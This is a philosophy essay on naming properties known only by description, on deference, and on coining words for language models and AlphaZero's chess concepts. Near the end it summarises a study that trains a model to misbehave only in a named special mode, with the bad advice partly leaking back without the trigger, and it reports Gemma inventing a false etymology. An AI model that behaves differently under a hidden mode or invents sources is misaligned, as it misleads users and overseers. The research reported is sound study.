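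Janssens's *De Jure Rigidity* gives a different answer, starting from the two readings of "My true love's eyes are the colour of the sky". The phrase "the colour of the sky" can designate blue non-rigidly, or it can rigidly designate the property of being the sky's colour. Janssens thinks that a description is rigid only if the same thing happens to satisfy it in every possible situation, as with "the smallest prime", whereas a name is rigid because people stipulated what it refers to. Besson defends a similar view of natural kind terms, and adds that they keep their referents even when we describe situations in which those referents don't exist. Schwartz and some others have concluded instead that rigidity is of no use for general terms.

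Besson's view suits "K" best, since the engineers introduced it by stipulation. But the stipulation "let's call the property the model uses 'K'" is open to Devitt's question, because "the property the model uses" could mean either the condition or the property of having whatever the model uses. The engineers can resolve this by adding that they mean the property that fills the role, not the property of having something that fills it. They don't need to know anything about the condition to do this, as they would to settle the question of breadth.

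### Naming what fills a role without learning what it is

Suppose exactly one property of the intended kind fits the engineers' description. In "Ramseyan Humility" (2009), Lewis argues that people can name properties in this way and yet never be able to learn which properties they have named. His argument is about the fundamental properties of physics, those not made up of any others. Schwarz sets out its assumptions and quotes the central passage in *Lewis's argument for Humility*. The argument goes roughly as follows.

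1. Let T be the true and complete theory of fundamental physics. Its terms for fundamental properties get their meaning from T, so "mass" names whatever does what T says mass does.
2. The rest of our language can express every possible observation. It names fundamental properties only as the things that fill certain roles.
3. T and its Ramsey sentence, which says only that some properties fill the roles, logically imply the same sentences in the rest of our language.
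4. The evidence for T consists of its successful predictions. By steps 2 and 3, the Ramsey sentence makes the same predictions, so any evidence for T is equally evidence for the Ramsey sentence.
5. One set of properties actually fills the roles, but others could have. Two fundamental properties might have swapped roles, for example.
6. The Ramsey sentence is true whichever properties fill the roles. So no observation can tell us which ones do.

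We can know that something fills the mass role without knowing which of the candidates it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties* calls this missing knowledge "knowledge-which", a term from Tom McClelland.

Step 5 assumes that a property is something over and above what it does. Anyone who thinks that having mass is just behaving as massive things do will reject it. Other critics accept step 5 for the sake of argument but dispute other steps. Leuenberger (2010), in *Humility and constraints on O-language*, finds the assumption about what our language can express highly implausible. Schwarz objects to the move from step 3 to step 4. "I have a hand" and "I have something" logically imply the same sentences of a language without the word "hand", but only the first gives us reason to expect a limb. Two theories can therefore have the same logical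 consequences in such a language without making the same predictions.

Ann Whittle's reply is the most relevant to the engineers. She argues that Lewis sets too high a standard for knowing which property fills a role, and she proposes a more lenient one. On a lenient enough standard, a physicist who can say what mass does already knows which property it is. Dustin Locke, in *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility*, answers that Lewis's demanding standard captures at least one legitimate sense of "identify". Both seem right about some uses of the word. Nobody would think the detective had identified the murderer if he could say only that the murderer is whoever murdered Mr. Body.

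The engineers are in the detective's position when they say that K is whatever the model uses. Lewis's argument does not mean they must stay there, except in the very demanding sense in which he thinks our ignorance of fundamental properties extends to almost everything made of them, including cobalt. His argument depends on there being no observable difference between the candidates, but moving a cell reveals a difference between the condition and the bench. An engineer who thinks of trying this can rule out the bench, even if she never acquires a concept of the remaining property.

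## Whether a name introduced by description lets its user think about the property

If the engineers' stipulation succeeded, "K" names the material condition, and an engineer who says "K is probably worst near the edge of the electrode" has said something about that condition. It is less clear whether she has thought something about it. She may have only the more general thought that the property the model uses, whichever it is, is worst near the edge. Philosophers call a thought about a particular thing a singular thought, to distinguish it from a thought about whatever fits some description. They disagree about whether people can acquire singular thoughts just by introducing a name.

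### Acquaintance and description

The dispute goes back to Bertrand Russell. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he says that we are acquainted with the things we are aware of directly, without inference. He thought these include our own sensations and some properties and relations, such as whiteness. We know everything else, including tables and other people, only by description, as "the so-and-so". He also held that we can understand a proposition only if we are acquainted with everything in it. On this view, Bismarck could perhaps make judgments that contained Bismarck himself, but everyone else had to think of him under a description, such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire", and their judgments contained the parts of the description instead of the man.

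Russell applied the distinction to properties too, and thought we know some of them only by description. K would be one of these. On his view, the engineer's thought about the electrode contains the ideas of a model and of what it uses, but not the condition itself.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now generally think Russell's conditions are too strict, and commonly assume that we can have thoughts that contain Aristotle. But one can relax the conditions a good deal and still think a description is not enough for such thoughts.

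### The contingent a priori

Saul Kripke used the standard metre to turn this into a puzzle about knowledge (pages 54 to 56 of his book, according to the 2011 lecture handout *Kripke's Naming and Necessity*). Someone who defines the metre as the length of stick S seems to know without measuring S that it is a metre long, although S might have had another length. Philosophers call a truth a priori if someone can know it without relying on observation, and contingent if it could have been false. The truth that S is a metre long seems to be both, though it had been natural to assume that no truth was.

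The same argument for K goes as follows.

1. On 1 March, an engineer stipulates that "K" names the property the March model uses, if there is exactly one.
2. She therefore knows, without examining the model or any cell, that the following sentence is true: "If the March model uses exactly one property, it uses K."
3. She understands this sentence, and anyone who understands a sentence and knows that it is true knows the fact it states.
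4. "K" contributes only the property it names. So the fact is about the material condition itself.
5. The fact is contingent. If the engineers had trained the model on temperature alone, it would have used exactly one property, early warming, and not the condition.
6. So the engineer knows a contingent fact about the material condition without having examined anything.

The step about contingency relies on "K" being rigid. Ruffino makes the same point about "one metre" in *Superficially and Deeply Contingent A Priori Truths*.

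The conclusion is hard to accept. *Semantic Stipulation and Knowledge De Re* describes people who come to know by stipulation where Osama bin Laden is, and then set off to collect the reward. If this worked, it would be "quasi-omniscience on the cheap", limited only by the size of our brains and the length of our lives. It clearly doesn't work, but it is hard to say why, because Le Verrier apparently named Neptune in just this way. Kripke also had doubts, and says in a footnote that it seems plausible that someone who sets up a system of measurement has not, in some sense, learned any new information about the world.

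### Knowing that a sentence is true

Keith Donnellan denies that Le Verrier, by stipulating what "Neptune" refers to, came to know the fact stated by "Neptune, if it exists, disturbs the orbit of Uranus." He thinks Le Verrier knew only that the sentence was true. You would have the same kind of knowledge if a reliable friend who speaks Hungarian told you that a certain Hungarian sentence was true, but you didn't know what it meant.

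The comparison is inexact because the engineer wrote the rule that gives "K" its referent, so she knows much more about her sentence than you know about the Hungarian one. Donnellan also has a test that does not depend on the comparison. Roughly, we imagine that the speaker later meets the thing and reports the earlier knowledge in its presence. Suppose Le Verrier met some inhabitants of Neptune and told them, "I knew, just by making up a name, that if one planet was disturbing Uranus, it was yours." This sounds false. It would be just as odd for the engineer to look at the condition through a chemist's microscope and say she had known since March, without looking, that the model used *this* if it used exactly one property.

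But it would sound fine for Le Verrier to tell the Neptunians that he had worked out where their planet would be. He formed this belief before anyone looked for the planet, when he knew it only as the cause of the disturbance. So the test does not show that Le Verrier had no thoughts about Neptune. It may show only that we can't discover facts about a planet by stipulating a name for it.

### "Julius" and two kinds of contingency

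Gareth Evans questions a different step, the claim that a name contributes only its bearer to what the speaker knows. He introduces "Julius" as a name for whoever invented the zip (*The Varieties of Reference*, 1982, p. 31, cited in Chrisley's *Singular Terms and Reference*). Evans calls this a descriptive name. Like an ordinary name, it keeps its referent when we talk about other possible situations. But to understand "Julius was tall", one needs to know only that it is true if one person invented the zip and that person was tall. Evans thinks that someone who believes this sentence has the same belief as someone who thinks the inventor of the zip was tall.

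It follows that people can understand a descriptive name that has no bearer. Sainsbury, in *Names in free logical truth theory*, contrasts such names with what Evans calls Russellian names, which would have no significance without a bearer. If the model really adds up forty weak cues and "K" names nothing, the engineers' thoughts since March have still been intelligible, though many of them are untrue.

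Evans then distinguishes two kinds of contingency. A truth is superficially contingent if we can correctly say that it might have been false. It is deeply contingent if understanding it does not guarantee that it is true, so that its truth depends on how the world happens to be. The table concerns the sentence "If the March model uses exactly one property, it uses K." The rows are two situations in which the engineers might introduce "K", and the columns are the situations they might then describe.

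| The engineers introduce "K" where | Describing a situation where the model uses the condition | Describing a situation where the model uses bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| the model uses the condition | true | false |
| the model uses bench 4 | false | true |

The top row contains "false", so the sentence is superficially contingent. But whichever situation the engineers are in, the sentence is true when they use it to describe their own, as the diagonal from top left to bottom right shows. It is therefore not deeply contingent, and knowing it does not help them work out which situation they are in. "K makes cells fail" is different. It is true where the model uses the condition and false where it uses bench 4, since being measured on a bench doesn't damage a cell. To know this, the engineers have to investigate. So on Evans's account they know the first sentence a priori, but this is unsurprising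 because what they know says so little. (Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone later worked out a formal logic for the two kinds of necessity that go with this distinction.)

Savage, in *Descriptive Names and Shifty Characters*, raises a difficulty about how much of a name's meaning the description supplies. Suppose the police arrest the wrong man for the Ripper murders, everyone calls him "Jack the Ripper", and a prison guard remarks that Jack is very polite. When the truth comes out, people stop using the name for the prisoner and use it for the real murderer, which suggests that the description still matters. But even if the real murderer is rude, they don't conclude that the guard was wrong. Savage takes both reactions as evidence about what the name means, and concludes that the description continues to fix the name's referent over time but is not the name's content.

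The engineers might make the same sort of mistake. They might spend a year studying a harmless grey film that they take to be K, and write in their notes that K is grey. Once they discovered the mistake, they would stop calling the film "K", but they would probably still say the note was about the film. Perhaps this shows only that people can talk about one thing while using a name for another. In an example from Kaplan's *Bob and Carol and Ted and Alice* (1973), someone introduces Julius Moravcsik to Kaplan as Jaakko Hintikka, and Kaplan later remarks on Hintikka's unusual Finnish accent. Kaplan says that he is talking about Moravcsik, but that the name still refers to Hintikka.

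### Kaplan and the unborn child

David Kaplan changed his mind about whether a name introduced by description lets its user think about the thing named. His example is "Newman 1", a name for the first child to be born in a future century.

In "Quantifying In" (1968), on pages 200 and 201, Kaplan refuses to let the name give him beliefs about the child. He compares names to pictures. A picture may look like a person without being a picture *of* that person, which requires the person to have played the right part in producing it. A police artist's drawing from witnesses' reports is a picture of the criminal, however bad the likeness. If an artist combines common facial features, the result may look exactly like someone, but it is not a picture of him. For a name to represent a person to someone called Ralph, Kaplan requires three things:

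- the name denotes the person;
- it is a name *of* that person for Ralph, in the causal sense;
- it is vivid enough, which means roughly that Ralph has plenty of detail to go with it.

This prevents Ralph from acquiring a suspect too easily. If he believes that there are spies and that no two are the same height, he can infer that the shortest spy is a spy. But he suspects nobody in particular.

"K" does better on this test than "Newman 1". The material condition affected the model's predictions, and those predictions led the engineers to introduce the name, whereas the unborn child has had no effect on anyone. In this respect "K" is more like the police artist's drawing. However, "K" probably fails the vividness requirement, because the engineers have so little detail to associate with it. Kaplan's example of a picture that lacks vividness is a faded one of a man in a cloak, seen from behind,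 lurking in shadow.

By 1973 Kaplan had loosened his requirements for naming. In appendices VII and XI of *Bob and Carol and Ted and Alice*, he says that a person who introduces a name need not know who or what the bearer is, and only has to specify it uniquely, even by pointing with closed eyes. "Newman 1" therefore refers to the child, but this doesn't settle whether anyone can have beliefs about the child.

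In note 76 of *Demonstratives*, Kaplan goes further and allows any definite description to fix what a name refers to. He says that introducing such a name lets us grasp propositions about a thing we had known only by description. He calls this "a form of cognitive restructuring" that broadens our range of thought. He adds that people seldom have a reason to do it, and asks why, except to confound the sceptics, anyone would want to refer directly to whoever will be the next president of Brazil.

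Kaplan's "Afterthoughts" (pages 603 to 607) partly restores the restriction. He still accepts note 76, on which an engineer can believe that K is worst near the edge, and the condition itself is part of what she believes. But he now doubts that this makes it right to say there is a property she believes to be worst near the edge. He also has some sympathy for the view that a name introduced without knowledge of its bearer lets its users express thoughts they cannot grasp.

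A derivation in note 72 of *Demonstratives* explains some of this caution. An engineer knows that dthat[the property the model uses] is the property the model uses, because that is a truth of logic. If the dthat-term contributes only the property, there is a property that she knows to be the one the model uses. This seems to mean that she knows which property it is, but she doesn't. Kaplan concludes that recognition, his term for knowing which thing one is referring to, must involve more than direct reference.

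He also thinks that language can let people think things that experience alone would not. His colour-blind dog can't think that he is wearing a red shirt, but his colour-blind colleague can, because the colleague has the word "red". The engineers are worse off than the colleague, who learned "red" from a community in which most people can see the colour. Nobody in the engineers' community has ever had a concept of K.

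### Knowing which thing one is thinking of

Evans uses the name "Russell's Principle" for the requirement that a person must know which thing a judgment is about in order to make it. He thinks this requires being able to distinguish the thing from everything else. Suppose a man once saw two identical steel balls circling a point, and now remembers nothing that distinguishes one from the other. Evans thinks the man cannot have a thought about just one of them, although both balls helped to cause his memory.

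The engineers are not quite like this man, because their description distinguishes the condition from bench 4, although they cannot yet tell which of the two it fits. Evans allows that a person can distinguish a thing by knowing a fact true of it alone, but he counts a thought that relies only on such a fact as descriptive. He was writing about objects, and he held that an adequate idea of an object requires knowing what it would be for it to be one that we think of in more basic terms. The nearest equivalent for a property might be knowing what it would take for K to be some property that one already has a concept of. The engineers know this for any state they can conceive of, since K is that state if the model's feature tracks it, but they don't have a concept of the state that K actually is.

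Sainsbury argues that the demand for an adequate idea conflicts with Evans's view that names are easy to acquire. If learning a name also enables people to think about its bearer, then they can do so without an adequate idea. Evans would have to change his views substantially to avoid the conflict.

Some philosophers reject the acquaintance requirement altogether. Robin Jeshion defends the straightforward reading of Kripke's argument against Donnellan, and holds that Le Verrier could have beliefs about Neptune itself based on a description. In later work she adds that the thing must matter to the thinker's plans, interests or feelings. This would explain why "Newman 1" seems like an idle trick and "Neptune" does not. "K" easily meets her condition, because the engineers care why their batteries fail.

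In *The Reference Book* (2012), John Hawthorne and David Manley argue that neither reference nor singular thought requires acquaintance, even in the weaker sense of a causal link. They point out that our willingness to say that someone has a belief about a particular thing varies with the conversation. It would therefore be unwise to infer a fixed condition on thought from our reluctance to say that Ralph has a belief about the shortest spy in particular. In a note to "Afterthoughts", Kaplan similarly suspects that the conditions depend on the topic and on what the speakers want to know.

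People who want the reward for finding bin Laden care about his hiding place, so Jeshion's condition doesn't explain why naming it is useless. But a defender of easy singular thought can say that these people do have thoughts about the place. They just don't know how to get there or find it on a map, and the reward is for knowing that. This seems right, and suggests that the acquaintance requirement rests on conflating thinking about a thing with knowing which thing it is.

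### Properties that nobody could understand

The distinction matters most for properties we can never grasp. McGinn's "P", the property of the brain that explains consciousness, is supposed to be one of these. He argues that neither introspection nor the study of the brain leads to P. Introspection shows us conscious states but not how they depend on the brain. When we examine a brain, we perceive tissue and activity in space, and nothing we could perceive there would explain consciousness. He also thinks we cannot infer P as physicists inferred atoms, because explaining what we observe in the brain will only ever require more physical properties. A critic can deny that last claim, since scientists have often introduced concepts quite unlike anything they had observed.

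Thomas Nagel argues in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) that there may be facts which humans could never represent, even if the species lasted forever, because our minds cannot form the right kind of concept. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagines a world whose inhabitants all have a permanent mental age of nine. They cannot understand general relativity, although it may be true of their world. One of them wonders whether there are truths that none of them could ever grasp. Another, whom Nagel names after the philosopher Donald Davidson, replies that the suggestion makes no sense. We can see that the first is right, and Nagel thinks we could be in a similar position.

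An old objection is that nobody can give an example of an inconceivable property without conceiving of it. George Berkeley argued in this way that we cannot conceive of a tree that nobody is thinking of, since we are thinking of it ourselves. Nagel needs only the claim that I can conceive that there is some property no human grasps, and for this I need only the concepts of a property, a human and grasping. To object to Nagel in this way is to confuse that claim with the contradictory claim that there is some property that I grasp and no human grasps.

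McGinn is more exposed to the objection, because he names his property and makes particular claims about it. If using "P" enables him to think about P, he can't also say that no human could. But he says only that we cannot grasp P, in the sense of forming a concept that explains what it is. On Evans's view, McGinn's thoughts about P consist of familiar concepts, such as the brain and explanation, so they don't require a concept of P. On Jeshion's view, they are about P itself but do not reveal what it is. Both views are consistent with McGinn's claim.

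The objector might insist that "the property that explains consciousness" already expresses a concept of P. We can use "concept" this way, but then we also have a concept of whatever the cleverest being in the galaxy is thinking about, and the nine-year-olds have a concept of whatever explains gravity, even though they don't understand relativity.

Even in this generous sense, some properties may lie beyond our concepts. We could put all the finite strings of English words in an infinite numbered list, but Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list can include every set of whole numbers. So if there is a property for each of these sets, some properties have no English description that applies to them alone. Nobody could give an example, because giving one would require such a description. Pointing, or words like "this", may let speakers single out a few more things, though perhaps not properties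 like these.

### What follows for the engineers

Suppose a chemist identifies the material condition in November and teaches the engineers what it is. On Donnellan's view, the engineers can now think about that condition for the first time, whereas in March they knew only that certain sentences were true. On Evans's view, they have been thinking about K since March, but only as whatever property the model uses.

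On Jeshion's view and on Hawthorne and Manley's, the engineers have had beliefs about the condition all along, and in November they learn that it is the one the chemist has been studying. Kaplan compares this with the case of the Babylonians, who knew what Hesperus was and what Phosphorus was, but not that they were the same planet.

If the condition is closed to human minds, no chemist will ever explain it. Donnellan would then have to say that nobody will ever know the facts expressed by the engineers' sentences about K, no matter how many of those sentences the engineers know to be true. Jeshion could say that the engineers know a good deal about K, such as how often cells with it fail, without knowing what it is. Whichever view is right, the engineers would run the same experiments and would still need the model's output to tell whether a new cell has K.

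## Using a word as a more capable speaker means it

The battery model outputs a prediction for each cell but no words, so the engineers had to describe the property it uses. Suppose the factory also uses a language model, a neural network that produces text, to read the same logs and write a short report on each cell. The word "brindled" starts to appear in the reports on certain cells, and these cells often fail. Nobody at the factory knows what the word means when applied to a battery cell. But the engineers start using it too, and ask each other how many of Tuesday's cells are brindled. When a visitor asks what they mean by the word, they say they mean whatever the model means by it.

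Philosophers call it deference when a speaker uses a word with the meaning that somebody else gives it. Deference seems to require even less of the engineers than a description does, since they needn't mention features or predictions, but it requires more of the model, which now has to mean something by the word.

### How people borrow words from each other

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech. He understands either word to mean roughly a large tree that loses its leaves. But if he calls a beech an elm, he has said something false. Putnam explains this by a "division of linguistic labour". Many people buy and wear gold, but only a few can reliably tell it from similar metals, and the rest depend on them. He proposes that every language has some words that most speakers can use only because they cooperate with the few who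 know how to recognise the thing.

Putnam still expects ordinary speakers to know something about the words they use. If someone points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger, there is little point in discussing tigers with them. The engineers probably know enough about "brindled" to meet this requirement, since they know that it applies to battery cells and that brindled cells tend to fail.

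Tyler Burge, in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), extends the point from words to thoughts. A man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Burge says that the man really had believed, falsely, that he had arthritis in his thigh. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. There, what he tells his doctor is true, and he has no beliefs about arthritis, even though the two cases differ only in how other people use the word.

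Burge rejects the objection that the man was mistaken only about the word "arthritis". The objection does seem strained, because the man was worried about his leg, not about English. If Burge is right, an engineer who thinks that brindled cells always come from the damp end of the building has a belief about being brindled, and that belief may be false. She shows that she is deferring if she gives it up when the model's reports contradict it.

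Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference*, distinguishes the producers of a name from its consumers. Producers have dealings with the person who bears the name and know them by it. Consumers have only picked up the name from other people. If the bearer moves to Leeds, a producer can find this out first-hand and tell the consumers, who can only pass on what they have heard. After the last producer dies, consumers can go on referring to the person, but nobody can add new information from knowing the person first-hand. Evans was writing about names for individuals, but the distinction carries over to "brindled", for which the model is the only producer.

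### Recanati's deferential operator

A pupil hears her teacher say that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. She doesn't know what a synecdoche is, but she believes the claim because she trusts the teacher. The anthropologist Dan Sperber held that a belief like hers is only half-formed, consisting of a partly understood sentence and the thought that it is true because the teacher said it.

In "Can We Believe What We Do Not Understand?" (1997), François Recanati replies that her thought has a complete content. He thinks it contains a tacit "deferential operator", written Rₓ( ), which applies to a word σ. The rule, in Kaplan's terms of character and content, is roughly this:

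*When the speaker tacitly refers to x, Rₓ(σ) has the content that σ has for x, given the character that x attaches to σ.*

Here x may be one person or a whole community. For the pupil, x is the teacher, who uses "synecdoche" to mean a certain figure of speech, so the pupil's belief is about that figure. The teacher determines what the belief is about but is not part of its content. For the engineers, x is the model, and they can sensibly say that these cells would have been brindled even if nobody had built the model.

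The rule yields nothing if x attaches no character to the word, as when a teacher has made up a term to sound learned. It can also yield the wrong result if speakers are careless about who x is. "Brindled" is an English word for the streaked coat of some dogs and cattle, so if the engineers defer to English speakers in general, they are calling the cells streaked. If one engineer defers to the model that wrote the first reports, and another to whichever model is now running, they may be talking about different properties without noticing.

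### Whether a language model can lend a word

A speaker can therefore defer to an expert on what a word means only if the expert uses it with a settled meaning, the speaker intends to use it with that same meaning, and the two are in contact.

Contact is the easiest requirement to meet, since the engineers read the reports. Evans would also ask whether the model has dealings with the cells. It receives a new log from each one, so it is arguably a producer. Like most people who write articles about batteries, a model that had only read those articles would be a consumer.

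The intention to keep the meaning has to come from the engineers. In Kripke's example, a man who lacks this intention hears the name "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark. An engineer could do something similar by accident if she came to rely on a grey film to sort the cells and stopped checking the reports. A language model also borrows nearly all its words, and philosophers disagree about whether it has intentions of any kind. But training penalises it for departing from the way people write, which has some of the same effects as an intention to keep the meaning.

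It is much harder to say whether the model's word has a settled content. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning from it. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) draw on Putnam and Kripke to suggest otherwise. Putnam's "elm" refers to elms because of the word's history in a community, regardless of what is in his head, so perhaps a model's "elm" refers to elms for the same reason.

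But if that is why a model's words refer, deferring to the model means deferring indirectly to human experts. Someone who uses "elm" to mean whatever the model means by it is, through the model, deferring to botanists. To refer to a property that no human grasps, the overseer needs a word that the model uses in its own way, and no human practice can settle what that word means.

Suppose the model's reports describe 100 cells as brindled. Of these, 97 have the material condition, and the other 3 are sound cells with a loose cable that bent the voltage curve. "Brindled" may stand for the material condition, in which case the model was wrong three times, or for a bent curve, in which case it was right every time. If a doctor misuses "arthritis", other doctors can correct her, and their agreement helps to fix what counts as a mistake. The engineers have only one expert, the model. They could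 run a second copy, but it would probably agree with the first. A better test would be to tell the model about the cable and see whether it withdraws the word. Its response would be some evidence of what it meant, provided that it would not withdraw the word whenever somebody objected.

### A word for what a model counts as good

Researchers have begun to introduce new words into language models. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt and colleagues recommend new words partly to guard against wishful thinking. OpenAI's researchers found a single neuron whose activation correlated with the positive or negative tone of a text, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A made-up label would have reminded everyone that the neuron's version of sentiment probably differs from ours.

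Most of their new words teach a model something that people already understand, such as how long an answer should be. One word is instead supposed to stand for what Gemma, a small language model from Google, counts as a good answer. They had Gemma answer a varied set of instructions several times each and score its own answers, then kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answer to each instruction. They added the new word to Gemma's vocabulary and used it in place of "good" in the request "give me a response you think is good". During training, they adjusted only the new word, to make the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

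To test it, they used the new word to request 50 "extremely good" answers and 50 "extremely not good" ones, and had Gemma score them all. The averages were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. The gap is small, though Gemma gives most things a 4. Gemma produced an effusive recipe when asked for a "good" tiramisu recipe, but refused when asked for one that was "not good", on the grounds that it might be unsafe.

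The refusal is informative because refusals were often among the answers that Gemma scored lowest. It also raises the problem of proxies, since the word could stand for quality as Gemma judges it or for something closer to "not a refusal", and we cannot tell which from the two averages. Hewitt and colleagues trained the word to fit a description, roughly "whatever separates the answers Gemma scores high from those it scores low". They could guess at what the word picked out by reading the outputs, as the engineers could by examining flagged cells.

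### Asking a model what a word means

An overseer who defers to a human expert can usually ask what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried this with a later version of Gemma. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers added one new word at a time, initially gave it the embedding of a neutral word, and then trained only that embedding.

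The training data for each new word came from 700 questions, sampled three times each. Each question was followed by the request "Give me a ___ answer", with the word in the blank, and then an answer of the desired kind, such as a single sentence or something flattering. The data didn't include a definition of the word. The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, along with twelve open-ended questions, and a stronger model, Gemini, condensed Gemma's answers to those questions into an instruction.

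To check these explanations, they replaced the new word with its synonym or description and looked at whether Gemma behaved in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the distance from Gemma's ordinary behaviour to the training examples that the replacement covers:

score = (result − ordinary behaviour) / (training examples − ordinary behaviour)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2. One of Gemma's synonyms was "statement", and answers averaged 7.0 sentences when the request was for a "statement" answer. The score is (7.0 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 86%.

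| Kind of answer the word stood for | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did surprisingly well. Gemma had learned from examples alone to give wrong answers on request, and could then describe some of what it had learned. In one reply, it compared the answers to "a digital shrug".

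But a high score does not show that the description means the same as the word. The training examples for "wrong" were answers with factual errors or fatal flaws. The description that scored 127% specifies random words, strings of characters, misspellings and refusals to engage. A judge would rate most such answers as wrong, so the description passes, although it picks out a different kind of wrong answer from the training examples.

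In an informal trial, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for its single-sentence word. No English speaker would expect "Give me a lack answer" to mean anything, but the prompt cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median answer from Gemini, which had never seen the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

Gemma also generated a made-up etymology to explain why "lack" was a synonym. It gave the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and included a pronunciation. The synonym still changed the behaviour of two models, so an overseer who dismissed it because of the etymology would have missed a real effect.

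Some of the synonyms may have more to do with the word whose embedding was used to start training than with what Gemma learned. The word for answers full of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", none of which had much effect. The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise".

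Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also trained a word for a property that people cannot easily recognise, that of being an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. When asked for such an answer using the new word, Gemma gave one 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it was shown five examples instead. So a word can be useful for a property that its users know only by description. But here Gemini's probabilities showed which answers had the property, and the engineers have nothing like that for K.

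### How settled the new words are

Later experiments suggest that what a model can report about a new word depends on the circumstances. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) reports that a model occasionally answers a question about one new word by making up another. A person deferring to the model on the first word's meaning would then need both words explained.

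*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes a test in which ten trained embeddings, placed before a list of numbers, led a small frozen model to give the list's sum or product without any instruction. When asked about the embeddings outside the context they were trained in, the model produced gibberish, including scraps of Hebrew and Greek. When the question kept that context, the model could describe the task, often exactly. Recanati's rule refers to the content a word has for x, as though that content were the same in every context. For these models, it may be safer to specify the context too.

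Developers do not have full control over a new word even when they write its definition. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, wanted a model to confine bad behaviour to a special training mode. They coined a word for the mode because a new word has no associations to interfere. The word also had no meaning, so they first trained the model on some 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents describing AI systems that misbehave in this mode and nowhere else. They then trained the model to give risky advice while telling it that it was in the mode.

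Outside the mode, this model gave bad advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same instructions without the documents. However, prompts that resembled the ones from training brought back some of the bad behaviour, even without the word. The benefit also did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model. The documents clearly define where the word applies, but from the model's behaviour alone we would infer a vaguer meaning.

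### Teaching chess concepts without any words

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays better than any human but cannot talk, so nobody can defer to its words. People might still learn its concepts in some other way. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach some of these concepts to four of the world's best players, named in their 2023 preprint as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

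The researchers first had to find concepts without knowing what they were looking for. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. They took the network's activations at each step t of the continuation it preferred, z⁺, and of one it rejected, z⁻. They then looked for a direction v in activation space that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

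The constraint requires the preferred continuation to score at least as high along v as the rejected one throughout. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, favours a direction that involves few neurons. This specifies each concept by its role, as something more present in the plans AlphaZero prefers.

Many of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar to chess players. To filter them, the researchers collected positions that exemplified each direction and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on them. They kept a direction only if this training helped the weaker version find the stronger version's moves in new positions, which removed 97.6% of the directions. They then tested whether each remaining direction was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, and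 dropped the 27.1% that were not.

The grandmasters first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept at any stage.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
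| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, a player developed the bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that would weaken the black king, and then retreated it. The weakness makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four new ones afterwards.

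Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, and the numbers are small. The puzzles were split at random between the tests before and after the teaching, so the later ones may have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned only to look for odd moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped test for this, and the researchers did use such a comparison when training the weaker program. On the other hand, the scoring may have understated what the players learned. Schut and colleagues report in the preprint that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the later puzzles and then chose another.

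If the improvement is real, the players gained some ability to recognise where a concept applies, but it is less clear that they can say what the concept is. The researchers offer only rough descriptions and admit that it may not be obvious what the example positions have in common. A grandmaster could be like a technician who can feel that an electrode has dried too fast but cannot explain how they can tell.

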